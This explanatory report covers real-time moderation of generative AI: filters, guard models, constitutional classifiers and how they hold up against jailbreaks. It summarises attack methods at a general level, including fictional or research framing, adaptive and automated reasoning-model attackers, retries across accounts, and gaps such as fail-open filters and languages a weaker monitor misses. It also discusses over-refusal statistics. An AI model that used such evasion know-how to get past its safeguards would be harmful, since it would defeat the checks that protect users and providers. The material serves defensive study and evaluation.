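# Real-time content moderation for generative AI under growing adversarial prompting

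## What moderation of generative AI does and where it sits

Moderation of generative AI means stopping harmful requests to a generative model, and harmful output from it, while people are using it. A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or other material in response to an instruction, called a prompt. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are the most familiar examples. The companies that run them, called providers, place automatic and human checks around the model, which together form the moderation system. Moderation is difficult because people who want harmful material rephrase their requests until one works, while ordinary users ask about poisons, weapons and break-ins for legitimate reasons.

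Most of the automatic checks are classifiers, or filters, which are models that score how likely a text, image or conversation is to break a rule. Some classifiers are guard models, which are language models trained or instructed to judge another model's prompts and answers. The rules cover subjects such as hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, the four main categories in Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, which documents the filters on its Azure cloud service. For the most capable models, providers add rules against help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons.

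### One request, from the account to the archive

Suppose a parent wants to store the cleaning products under the sink safely and asks a chatbot which ones give off poisonous gas if they mix. The question resembles a request for poison, and each stage of the moderation system has different information for distinguishing the two.

Before any classifier reads the question, the provider can check whether the account has previously broken rules, whether its owner is probably a minor and whether the owner belongs to a vetted organisation. This takes almost no time because the provider worked out the account's standing earlier, and that standing can affect every later step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), about preparations for releasing a model with strong hacking abilities, describes a wider range of refusals for accounts that the company rates as higher risk. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3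 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes users whom staff have vetted by hand and whose answers the live filters do not restrict. If the parent is using another company's app built on the provider's model, the provider sees the app maker's account instead of the parent's. OpenAI therefore recommends in its developer documentation that app makers send a stable, disguised identifier for each user, which lets OpenAI cut off one person without cutting off the whole app.

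Next, the prompt filter reads the question and any earlier conversation that the provider passes to it. No answer exists yet, so the filter has to estimate from the input alone what kind of answer would follow. It has a fraction of a second to do this, because the parent is waiting for a reply. Azure returns an error message instead of an answer when a prompt falls in a filtered category at a filtered severity. Uploaded images allow a quicker check. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company compares their hashes, a sort of digital fingerprint, with databases of known child sexual abuse material.

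If the question passes, it reaches the main model along with the rest of the conversation and any instructions from the app's maker. The model may spend several seconds reasoning before it writes. Its developer has trained it to decline certain requests, but a trained refusal can be partial. The model can tell the parent which products to keep apart and leave out anything that would help somebody produce the gas on purpose. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the same approach to questions about violence, in which ChatGPT should discuss them for factual, historical or educational purposes but omit detailed operational instructions.

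The answer filter has the best evidence of any live check because it reads what the model wrote. A short warning about storage is plainly harmless, whatever the question looked like. If the provider uses streaming, which shows the answer piece by piece as the model writes it, the filter has to keep pace with the writing. Otherwise, it can check the complete answer before the parent sees any of it. When the model works as an agent, carrying out tasks through other software, there is more to check. Microsoft offers checks on the instruction an agent is about to send to a tool and on the material that comes back.

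When a filter fires, the system has to act at once. It can block the reply or use a fallback, which hands the request to a less capable model. Anthropic also uses what it calls response steering, which adds instructions to the main model's prompt to make the answer safer. If a user may be violating its policies, OpenAI sometimes delays the start of a streamed answer while it runs further checks.

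A filter can also fail to finish. On Azure, if the filtering system is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and Microsoft advises developers to check for the error note that accompanies the reply. This keeps the service running but occasionally lets an answer through unchecked. Blocking unfiltered requests instead would stop harmless conversations whenever the filter failed.

The provider may also keep a log, and practice varies. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, an analysis of two Anthropic models written for corporate customers, reports that Anthropic deletes retained traffic after 30 days in almost all cases, uses it only for safety purposes and records each time a person looks at it. Microsoft does not store prompts or answers for content filtering, although it separately monitors for abuse of the service.

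Later review uses whatever records the provider has kept, and nobody is waiting for the result. Anthropic notes that monitoring classifiers can outperform live ones because they don't face the same limits on delay and computing. Reviewers can also look across many conversations and may find that a message that seemed innocent belongs to a worrying series. At OpenAI, trained staff assess flagged accounts in context, the company bans those that have committed serious violations, and users can appeal. When the next request arrives, the account check finds any ban or warning.

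### How this differs from moderating a social network

Social networks usually moderate users' posts after they appear. *Generative AI regulation can learn from social media regulation* (2024) contrasts this with chatbots, which can prevent content from being created by refusing to reply. The paper also finds moderation in chatbots less visible. Other users may notice when a network removes a post or a person, but only the user who sent the prompt sees a chatbot's refusal.

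Social networks can rely on user reports and on lists of banned images that catch copies, but chatbot providers largely lack this help. A chatbot's answer has a single reader, who asked for it and has no reason to report it if their purpose is bad. The answer is also usually new, so it won't match any list of known material. Timing matters more for chatbots, too. A network that removes a post after an hour may still spare most of its audience, but removing dangerous instructions is too late once one person has copied them. This need for speed limits the choice of filter. OpenAI's technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model that reasons through a written policy, lists heavy demands on time and computing among the model's limitations.

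Moderating generative AI involves different material from moderating social media. *Llama Guard* (2023), the paper that introduced an early guard model, points out that language models write in a different style and at different lengths from people, and that the possible harms range well beyond the hate speech on which much earlier moderation concentrated. It adds that a prompt and its answer must be judged together. An answer such as "Yes, but double the amount for an adult" means little without the question. Researchers have plenty of labelled social media posts for training classifiers, but these cover only part of the task.

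Providers have a large advantage over social networks because they can retrain the model that produces the content. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) argues that this probably makes moderation of generative AI much more effective than moderation of social media. It also suggests that providers have a motive for caution, since it is unclear whether the legal shields that protect social networks extend to generative AI. Providers do have this greater control, but the claim about effectiveness remains a conjecture, and it is hard to check from outside when the failures happen in private conversations.

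### The basic terms

A second user might ask the chatbot for a short, polite email in which a parcel company asks a customer to confirm an address through a link. Honest businesses send messages like this every day, but this user intends to send it to strangers and steal their passwords. The email looks innocent, unlike the parent's question, which looked dangerous but was harmless.

Blocking the parent's question would be an over-refusal, or false positive, because the system would decline a request that it should have answered. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, warns against misreading a request as harmful because of "superficial features" and states that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. Writing the email for the fraudster would be an under-refusal, or false negative, because the system would let through something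 that it should have stopped. Reading that single request more carefully would not reliably prevent this, since an honest sender would use the same words. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from the account's other requests, if it has ordered the same email in the names of forty different companies. Both kinds of error cause harm, and a provider that reduces one by making its filter stricter or looser will usually increase the other.

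Some requests remain ambiguous even when their purpose seems clear. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Such knowledge is dual use, meaning it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. According to the same article, sophisticated attackers exploit this ambiguity by making dangerous work look like ordinary research.

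A jailbreak, or workaround, is a way of prompting that makes a model produce what its safeguards should have stopped. It is a jailbreak if the fraudster admits the purpose, is refused, and then gets the same email by presenting it as part of a story. The model's answer to the original request was an under-refusal without a jailbreak, because the user needed no trick to get the email.

A classifier produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold, the score above which the system acts. If the parent's question scores 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the system lets it through at a threshold of 0.8 but blocks it at 0.5. Azure's filters use four severity levels, from safe to high, and by default they act on prompts and answers of medium severity or above, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*.

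The flag rate is the share of all traffic on which a classifier fires, rightly or wrongly. If it fires on 20 of a day's 10,000 conversations, the flag rate is 0.2%. Developers can use this rate to choose a classifier's threshold. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set one classifier's threshold so that it would fire on 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of exchanges between people and chatbots. Some systems respond to a flag only by sending the conversation to a more careful check, so a flag does not always mean a refusal.

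### Why providers use both trained refusals and filters

A trained refusal is part of the main model. The developer trains the model on risky requests and suitable replies until it learns to decline or answer with care. An external filter is a separately trained classifier that can block an answer the main model would otherwise give.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an article about one family of external filters, notes that models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks despite extensive safety training. A likely reason is that the main model's job is to follow the instructions in a prompt, and a jailbreak consists of instructions. A classifier only returns a score, so a prompt that gets the main model to play a role does not necessarily change that score. Users can still trick classifiers with unusual prompts, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges. It describes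 trained refusals, classifiers and later analysis of misuse as imperfect defences that work better in combination.

Adding a filter to a model trained to refuse harmful requests helps most when the two defences fail on different requests. Suppose each misses one harmful request in ten. If their failures are unrelated, both miss only one in a hundred, but if they miss the same requests, the filter adds nothing and one in ten still gets through. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a family of models, says that the company trains its models' biological and chemical refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". Even one in a hundred is optimistic, because attackers search for requests that get past both defences. A second defence also blocks more harmless requests. If each wrongly blocks 1% of them and these errors are unrelated, together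 they block nearly 2%.

External filters let a provider set different limits for different users. OpenAI uses them to block some dual-use help that the GPT-5.6 models' training would allow, and offers vetted researchers more permissive access without training another model. A provider can also retrain a filter without changing the main model. Training a model to refuse allows responses that a block cannot provide, such as the partial answer that helped the parent or a reply that takes account of someone's distress. It also covers subjects for which nobody has built a filter.

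### Who runs the model

This arrangement depends on prompts and answers passing through the provider's computers. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy. The developer then has no account to suspend or log to review, and the person running the copy decides whether to install a filter. The model's trained refusals remain in the copy, but that person can weaken them with further training.

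Even on a provider's own platform, guardrails may not cover everything. Microsoft applies its guardrails to the models that Azure sells, except for prompts and answers processed by audio models. The guardrails also cover agents that customers build in Microsoft's own agent service, but not agents they built elsewhere and only registered on the platform.

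## Where new workarounds come from and why filters age

Developers train a classifier on examples collected before a certain date. After that the classifier stays the same, but the traffic it screens keeps changing, because attackers find new jailbreaks and ordinary users find new things to ask for. Researchers call this change distribution shift, or drift, and it can make the filter less accurate.

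Whether new workarounds keep increasing depends on what counts as new. People can combine old tricks into an almost unlimited number of working prompts. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques.

New methods seem to appear more slowly. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, searched ten months of archived copies of JailbreakChat, a site where users shared jailbreaks in 2023. They found 76 distinct jailbreaks that fit in a single message and could be used with any harmful request. They also re-examined 2,674 prompts that another public collection listed as jailbreaks, and confirmed only about 900 as reusable in this way. Many of the others were long role-plays written for one purpose. The growth in variants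 is clear, but there is less evidence that new methods are increasing, partly because most jailbreak collections are undated.

### People who look for workarounds

Curious users often share what they find. JailbreakChat published prompts after a brief check, and its members voted them up or down. Newcomers could copy the top-ranked prompts, while experienced users followed the latest discussion. Sharing lets people with no particular skill use a workaround, but it also makes the workaround easier to catch, because the developer can read the same website and the copies resemble one another. Piet and colleagues attribute much of the drift to providers training their models against known jailbreaks and users moving on to others.

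Organised abusers have more reason to keep a working method private. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the summary of an August 2026 podcast episode, mentions cells of the armed group Boko Haram that troubleshoot explosives with chatbots and train one another in jailbreaking. This account is second-hand and doesn't show how common such training is. OpenAI plans for organised attackers in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, where it considers cybercrime groups, cyberterrorists and states with moderate resources. If such a group keeps its workaround private, the provider may first see it in its own logs, after someone has used it.

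Paid researchers look for workarounds so that developers can block them. Four private firms spent more than a month attacking GPT-5.6 before its release. During the tests, OpenAI let them read its safety monitor's reasoning and see the classifiers' verdicts, which ordinary attackers cannot do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had similar access. Researchers without such an arrangement may find a serious weakness and have nobody suitable to report it to, which is why AI Frontiers calls for effective reporting channels.

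### AI models that write attacks

Developers and attackers can also use a language model to search for workarounds. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (*Nature Communications*), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) used four reasoning models as attackers. These are language models that work through a problem in steps before they answer. The researchers gave each attacker a harmful goal, suggested some kinds of persuasion and explained how to handle refusals. Each attacker then held a ten-turn conversation with a target model without further help.

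Each attacker pursued 70 harmful requests in seven categories against nine targets, and the targets received 25,200 messages in all. Three language models scored every reply for harm from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

The study's success rate of 97.14% means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one attacker got a top-scoring reply from at least one target. The share of individual replies that received the top score was much lower, at only 7.89% even on cybercrime, where the attackers did best. Across all four attackers, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring reply to 2.86% of the requests, GPT-4o to 61.43% and DeepSeek-V3 to 90%.

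Two control experiments suggest that the attackers' reasoning and persistence mattered. When the researchers sent the requests directly, even the weakest target gave a top-scoring reply to only 4.28% of them. When they used a model without special reasoning training as the attacker on a random subset of the requests, 4 of 900 replies received the top score. But reasoning did not guarantee success. Qwen3 235B, one of the four main attackers, succeeded on only 12.86% of the requests, largely because it kept revealing its tactics to the target.

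Hagendorff and colleagues could not check whether all the harmful answers were correct. Two of the three judges were also among the targets, though the researchers scored 100 replies themselves and agreed closely with the judges. A more important limit for moderation is that the study concentrated on the models' own refusals and discussed separate output filters only as a possible remedy. In another small test, the researchers added to every incoming message a fixed reminder about refusing. Only 5 of 900 attacking messages then got a top score, but the researchers did not measure how many harmless requests the reminder would block.

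The targets in that study are now old, and newer models have resisted automated attacks better. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) covers four families of attack and 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks. Disguising requests in a fixed way almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted over repeated attempts. The experiments used HackAgent, a toolkit that runs an attacker model against a target, scores the replies and logs every attempt (Franco, 2026).

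OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used more than 700,000 processor-hours, or about 80 years on one processor. The best jailbreak it found could at first complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks despite the safeguards, but completed none after repairs. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Attackers may not need to practise on the system they want to break. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026) describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open models and that also worked on the most advanced ones.

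### A detector left unchanged for nine months

Piet and colleagues measured how well a filter works as jailbreaks change if nobody updates it. Real traffic from a large provider would have been the best evidence, but privacy rules prevented them from using it, so they collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023, from public sources.

The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from forums and prompt-sharing sites. The other 3,000 simulate what people might have used. The researchers estimated how many votes each JailbreakChat prompt had on each day, then drew ten prompts a day at random, favouring prompts with many votes half the time, as a newcomer might, and prompts that were gaining votes quickly the other half. They paired nearly every jailbreak with a different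 harmful request, so that a detector could not succeed by memorising the requests.

One detector, a small language model, was trained on the first month of data, using labels that people had checked. It judged each prompt before any answer was generated. Over the next nine months, its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, or from one missed jailbreak in 500 to about one in 18.

The remedy was self-training. Each week the current detector labelled the new prompts, and the researchers treated those labels as correct and trained the next version on all the data so far. With the threshold set to block 0.1% of harmless prompts, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while the unchanged one caught 95.8%. Retraining with correct labels for every prompt also gave 99.7%, but it would have required people to label all the traffic.

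Self-training, in which a detector is retrained on its own labels, works if each new jailbreak looks enough like earlier ones for the current version to recognise it, even with less confidence. The next version learns from that example and can then recognise a slightly larger change. But if the detector labels an unfamiliar attack as harmless, retraining on that label reinforces the error.

The method also needs enough human-labeled data to start from. With only one week of human labels and a false positive rate of 0.3%, weekly self-training caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, while monthly self-training caught 95.6%, almost the same as the 95.5% caught without retraining. Retraining on only the least certain half of the prompts to save money did not help either. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 97.8% of jailbreaks, slightly fewer than the detector caught without retraining.

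When Piet and colleagues tested the self-trained detector on two automated attack methods absent from its training data, it caught only 10% and 14% of the attacks that had produced harmful answers. They therefore built a second tool, called active monitoring, which starts from an answer that looks harmful. It separates the jailbreak from the request, then tests whether the same jailbreak works with other harmful requests. This tool caught 51% and 79% of the new attacks. It was less accurate than the detector on familiar jailbreaks, and it needs a harmful answer to start, so it is better suited to discovering workarounds than to blocking their first use.

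### Whether the drift is still slow

Piet and colleagues concluded that reusable jailbreaks evolved slowly enough for self-training to keep up. Their conclusion concerns single-message jailbreaks that people wrote by hand in 2023. They assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or write prompts to defeat it. The simulation may have understated how quickly jailbreaks changed, because an old jailbreak could keep its votes, and so keep appearing in the data, after people stopped using it.

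The assumption about attackers is much harder to defend in 2026. An automated attacker searches for whatever defeats the current system, and what it finds may not resemble last week's jailbreaks. Skilled people can also outpace weekly retraining. OpenAI and AISI tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds, and OpenAI improved the system in response to each set of findings. AISI still found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours.

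Copied workarounds may still change slowly. Users have little reason to invent a new jailbreak while old ones work, and the success of combined public techniques in 2026 suggests that old ones still work on some models. Developers also keep old attacks in their tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes checking the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. Weekly self-training probably remains useful against copied workarounds, but it is a poor defence against anyone searching for what the filter misses.

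### Why retries matter

A filter that misses very few attempts can still fail against someone who keeps trying. Suppose it misses 1% of harmful attempts and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that the filter stops n attempts in a row is 0.99^n, so the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^n. That is about 10% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100, and 95% for 300.

Real attempts are not independent. If a user sends the same prompt 100 times, a classifier that always gives the same text the same score will block all 100 if it blocks the first. Slightly reworded copies also tend to get similar scores, so a hundred of them may give the user no better chance than a few independent attempts. In an extreme case, one jailbreak method in a hundred always beats the filter and the other 99 never do. If people choose among them at random, the filter misses 1% of attempts. Someone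 who picks one method at random and keeps repeating it has a 1% chance of ever succeeding, but someone who tries every method once is certain to succeed.

Attackers can improve their chances by learning from their own failures, as in the adaptive attacks on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, or from each other. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, the next person can start with it, and the filter's average miss rate no longer describes their chance of success. Attackers can also practise on an open model, where the provider cannot count their attempts.

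Account limits reduce the number of tries. If a provider suspends an account after five blocked attempts, its owner has a 4.9% chance of getting something through first, according to the calculation for independent attempts. Using twenty such accounts brings the chance back to 63%. The limit therefore depends on whether the provider can make new accounts hard to get or recognise that the same person controls them.

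Many harmful projects also need more than one answer. OpenAI estimates that meaningful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns. Suppose an attacker needs ten answers and must get each one past the filter separately. At a 1% success rate, this would take 1,000 attempts on average and use up about 200 accounts under the five-attempt rule. A universal jailbreak removes most of this work because the attacker searches once and reuses the result. OpenAI therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks and worries less about those that unlock a single task.

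Such limits can also catch honest people. A toxicologist whose ordinary questions often trigger the filter could reach five blocked requests before a careful attacker does.

### How ordinary use drifts

People ask for different things as they get used to chatbots. A filter trained mainly on short questions may later have to classify a novelist's monologue for a poisoner character, a role-playing game that lasts for weeks, or a nurse's notes full of abbreviations. These users aren't trying to avoid the filter, but their prompts may differ from the harmless examples in its training data.

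Changes in language can cause a filter to miss messages it should catch and flag harmless ones. Some young people write "unalive" instead of "kill" or "suicide", a habit they picked up on social networks. A filter that wasn't trained on the word might miss a request for help. Other users switch between languages in one sentence, which the main model may handle better than a small filter does. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) warns that an attacker could exploit this gap with a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model does not understand. The same weakness could lead a filter to misjudge harmless messages from bilingual users.

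Fiction and professional questions are especially difficult to moderate because attackers imitate them. Hagendorff and colleagues found an educational or research setting in 68.56% of the attacking models' messages, a hypothetical situation in 65.67% and dense technical jargon in 44.42%. Students, novelists and engineers also write this way. If a developer retrains a filter on many such attacks without adding similar harmless prompts, the filter may learn to treat the style itself as a warning sign.

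Tests can miss this problem if they leave out creative users. Piet and colleagues excluded the forum prompts labelled harmless because most came from communities devoted to role-playing and invented worlds, and so did not represent typical chatbot use. That was reasonable for estimating errors across all traffic, but their low false positive rates may not hold for people who mainly use a chatbot to write fiction.

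New professional uses are harder to moderate because people can disagree about whether a request is harmful at all. AI Frontiers recounts that in June 2026 the US government cut off access to Claude Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak for hacking, days after the model launched. Willison (2026) quotes an account in *The Atlantic* by the security researcher Katie Moussouris, in which Fable refused one request about deliberately insecure code but helped with another, more ordinary one. Moussouris thought the model was doing legitimate defensive work, as intended.

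That dispute does not fit the usual description of drift. Piet and colleagues assume that the mix of prompts, p(x), can change but the correct label for each prompt, p(y|x), stays fixed. However, a more capable model can make a once harmless coding request dangerous, and the correct label may depend on who is asking. A developer then has to revise old labels as well as collect new prompts.

### How much effort an attack takes

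The best-defended systems have become harder to attack. AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, for universal jailbreaks that would unlock help with biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier system in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. The later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. Even so, it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

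The improvement was uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of AISI, gave a figure of 5 hours for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models with published weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed systems. More capable models were not reliably safer, as differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. AISI attributes the gains mainly to the effort companies put into building and testing their defences.

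AISI's newer results concern hacking. In a spring 2026 test, AISI's red team needed about six hours to defeat GPT-5.5's safeguards, Digital Today reports. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. For the newest result, on GPT-5.6 in July, the only timing given is "often developed within hours". These figures cannot be treated as a simple continuation of the earlier trend, because they concern a different kind of misuse and AISI had inside information about GPT-5.6's safeguards that real attackers would lack.

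The money an attacker needs varies even more between providers. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested under the same conditions whether four models could be made to help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, with no universal jailbreak found below an estimated cost of $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. The GPT-5.6 result is compatible with AISI's success against the same family of models, because FAR.AI mostly combined public jailbreaks, while AISI's experts developed new ones using detailed feedback from the safeguards.

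Developers have continued to strengthen the models themselves. In its own tests of jailbreaks for hacking, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. External filters still have to catch the remaining 8.5%.

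## Filters that judge the prompt

The four main types of prompt filter differ in what they catch and in how quickly developers can add a new rule. For example, a provider might decide that its chatbot must not coach anyone under 18 in a dangerous stunt that is spreading among teenagers on social media.

### Word lists and small classifiers

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. The provider can add the stunt's name within minutes, and the check takes almost no compute. The list will block a teenager who asks how to do the stunt, and also a mother who asks whether it can cause brain damage. It will miss a teenager who misspells the name or describes the stunt without naming it. Word lists work best for text with hardly any innocent use, such as the web address of a known scam.

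A small classifier learns from labelled examples instead. *CREST* (2025) describes a typical one. Its developers took a compact language model already trained on text in many languages, added a final layer that outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and trained it on labelled prompts. Such a classifier processes the whole sentence, so it can learn to distinguish the mother's question from the teenager's. To teach it the new rule, though, the provider has to collect and label examples, then retrain and test the model, which is more likely to take days or weeks than minutes.

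### Guard models with fixed categories

A guard model is usually larger than these classifiers and starts with a broader knowledge of language. *Llama Guard* established the approach in 2023 with a fixed list of risk categories, though the list could be adapted to some extent. *Llama Guard* reports that the model did better on OpenAI's moderation dataset when its instructions included a few worked examples, and that further training it on another organization's rules took less data than training a new model.

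Qwen3Guard, a more recent guard from Alibaba's Qwen team, covers 119 languages and dialects, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). It sorts harmful content into eight categories, with a ninth for jailbreaks in prompts. One category includes dangerous activities that could lead to serious injury, so the guard might recognise the stunt even if nobody had heard of it when the team collected its 1.19 million training examples. But the category doesn't distinguish by age. None of the categories covers investment tips, so the provider would need to train the guard further or add another filter to enforce a rule against them.

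Qwen3Guard also has a "controversial" label for content that some providers would allow and others would not. To find such cases, the team used the fact that a model becomes more permissive if its training data contains more safe examples. They trained a strict model and a loose one on half the data, applied both to the other half, and marked the examples on which the two disagreed, then swapped the halves and repeated the process. A provider can treat "controversial" content as unsafe (the strict setting) or safe (the loose setting), so it can adjust how strict the filter is, but only within the existing categories.

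### Guard models that read the rules

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reasons through a written policy that the provider supplies along with the content, then gives a verdict. To cover the stunt, the provider could write a paragraph that defines it, limits the rule to users under 18 and exempts safety questions. The rule would apply from the next request if the system also passed on the user's likely age.

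OpenAI developed the approach in an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts. The company can change the tool's policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI released teen-safety rules as ready-made prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, which developers can use without training a model.

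A model that can take up a new rule quickly may still apply it incorrectly. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested the models on judging each text under several policies at once. The larger model got every label right for 46.3% of the texts, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. To save time and computing, the company uses smaller filters to select the content that Safety Reasoner checks.

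An outside test, *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), showed that exceptions cause particular trouble. It paired each of 1,000 conversations with three policies of increasing difficulty. The simplest had about 16 independent rules. The next added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest expressed similar rules in an invented vocabulary. The guard had to name exactly the rules the conversation broke, usually five to seven. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard managed this in 38.6% of cases with the simple policies, 2.0% with exceptions and conditions, and 0.2% with the invented vocabulary. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, scored 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9%.

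This scoring is harsher than moderation needs to be, because a filter that finds five of six broken rules will still block the conversation. Exceptions matter in practice, however. A guard that overlooks the exception for safety questions will refuse the mother, and one that applies it too readily will let a teenager through for mentioning safety. Zhang and colleagues found that models often over-applied exceptions after matching a single phrase. When the guard judged one rule at a time with the relevant exceptions attached, its exact score on the second set of policies rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. This method requires a separate judgment for every rule, so a provider with a long rulebook needs more computing to get the added accuracy.

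### Training a classifier from a constitution

Developers can also write a list of allowed and forbidden content, called a classifier constitution, and use it to produce training data for a faster classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic built its first filters of this kind.

The developers first write a list of harmful topics and a list of harmless ones. For a filter against chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The harmless list includes high-school chemistry, common medications and the properties of household chemicals, which would cover the parent's question about cleaning products. Without the harmless list, most of the chemistry examples used to train the classifier would be harmful, and it might learn to block the whole subject.

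A language model then writes requests for the items on both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. Anthropic used a model that it had trained to be helpful but not to refuse, because an ordinary chatbot would decline to write the harmful examples. A second model removes any refusals that still turn up.

These examples are too clean to resemble real attacks, so the developers translate and paraphrase them, change the surrounding instructions and apply known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once. Another model uses descriptions of known jailbreaks to write new attacks, some of which run over several turns. The harmless examples need the same variations, or the classifier may learn to treat the style itself as a sign of harm.

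The developers fine-tune a language model to give a verdict after reading the whole prompt. The training data includes ordinary harmless requests, which Anthropic obtained from contractors rather than from its users. The developers also train the prompt filter to block attempts to agree on a code with the main model, because a coded answer could get past the filter that reads answers.

The last step is to calibrate the filters on ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the prompt filter and the answer filter, and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. On multi-turn WildChat conversations, the filters could raise the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points. On single-turn WildChat conversations, the whole system could wrongly block at most 5%. A third limit applied to OR-Bench, a collection of harmless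 prompts that tend to provoke refusals.

To add the stunt, a provider would write a few lines for each list and repeat the procedure. This takes longer than editing a policy that a guard model reads, but nobody has to collect and label thousands of real prompts. The finished classifier also uses less compute than a model that reasons through the policy for every prompt.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies the method to a prompt filter with published weights. Its constitution has 2,940 subcategories, and each harmful one is paired with a harmless one that keeps the topic and vocabulary but changes the user's purpose. These pairs directly address cases such as a historian's question about bombs. The Qwen team also used pairs, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", but that pair teaches a model that "make" is not a dangerous word and doesn't help with the historian's question.

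### How the first constitutional classifiers performed

Anthropic tested a prototype with a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. It invited 405 people to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by the new filters, and about 183 actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent around 4,700 hours on it, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many of the questions it got the model to answer.

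None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. No report contained answers to more than five questions with detail similar to an unguarded model's, and no participant got such answers to more than six across all their reports. One report first looked like a complete success, but a software fault had let up to 128 tokens, or word fragments, through after the answer filter fired.

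The prototype resisted attacks, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which no provider would accept. The best attacks exploited the grading more than the filters. Some participants reworded a question until it sounded innocent, while others elicited very long answers that earned points for general technical detail. Both methods may have made the answers look more useful than they were.

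Sharma and colleagues argue that even an attacker who gets most answers could fail at a long project. If each of N steps needs a detailed answer and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting each answer, the chance of getting them all is 0.6^N, or about 0.6% for ten steps. This assumes the steps are independent and equally hard. The attacker might also find the missing answers elsewhere.

The team then built a version that was practical to deploy. They enlarged the harmless list, recalibrated the thresholds and based the filters on a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They ran an automated test with 5,681 jailbreak attempts that sought information about chemical weapons, using techniques kept out of the training data. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and less than 5% of the time with the filters. The first figure is high partly because the researchers had discarded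 attempts that failed even against a model without refusal training. On 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry. The filters also increased the computing needed by 23.7%.

The bounty participants did not attack this cheaper version, so the paper does not show that one system could both resist thousands of hours of human attacks and refuse only slightly more often.

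### What filters add to a model's refusals

Sharma and colleagues also tested a sample of the bounty participants' prompts against different combinations of defences. Even with no safeguards, the prompts succeeded only about 16% of the time, probably because participants had changed the questions so much that the answers were often no longer useful. Training the model to refuse harmful requests lowered this slightly, to 14%. Adding the prompt filter cut it to 2%, and adding the answer filter as well cut it to 0.5%.

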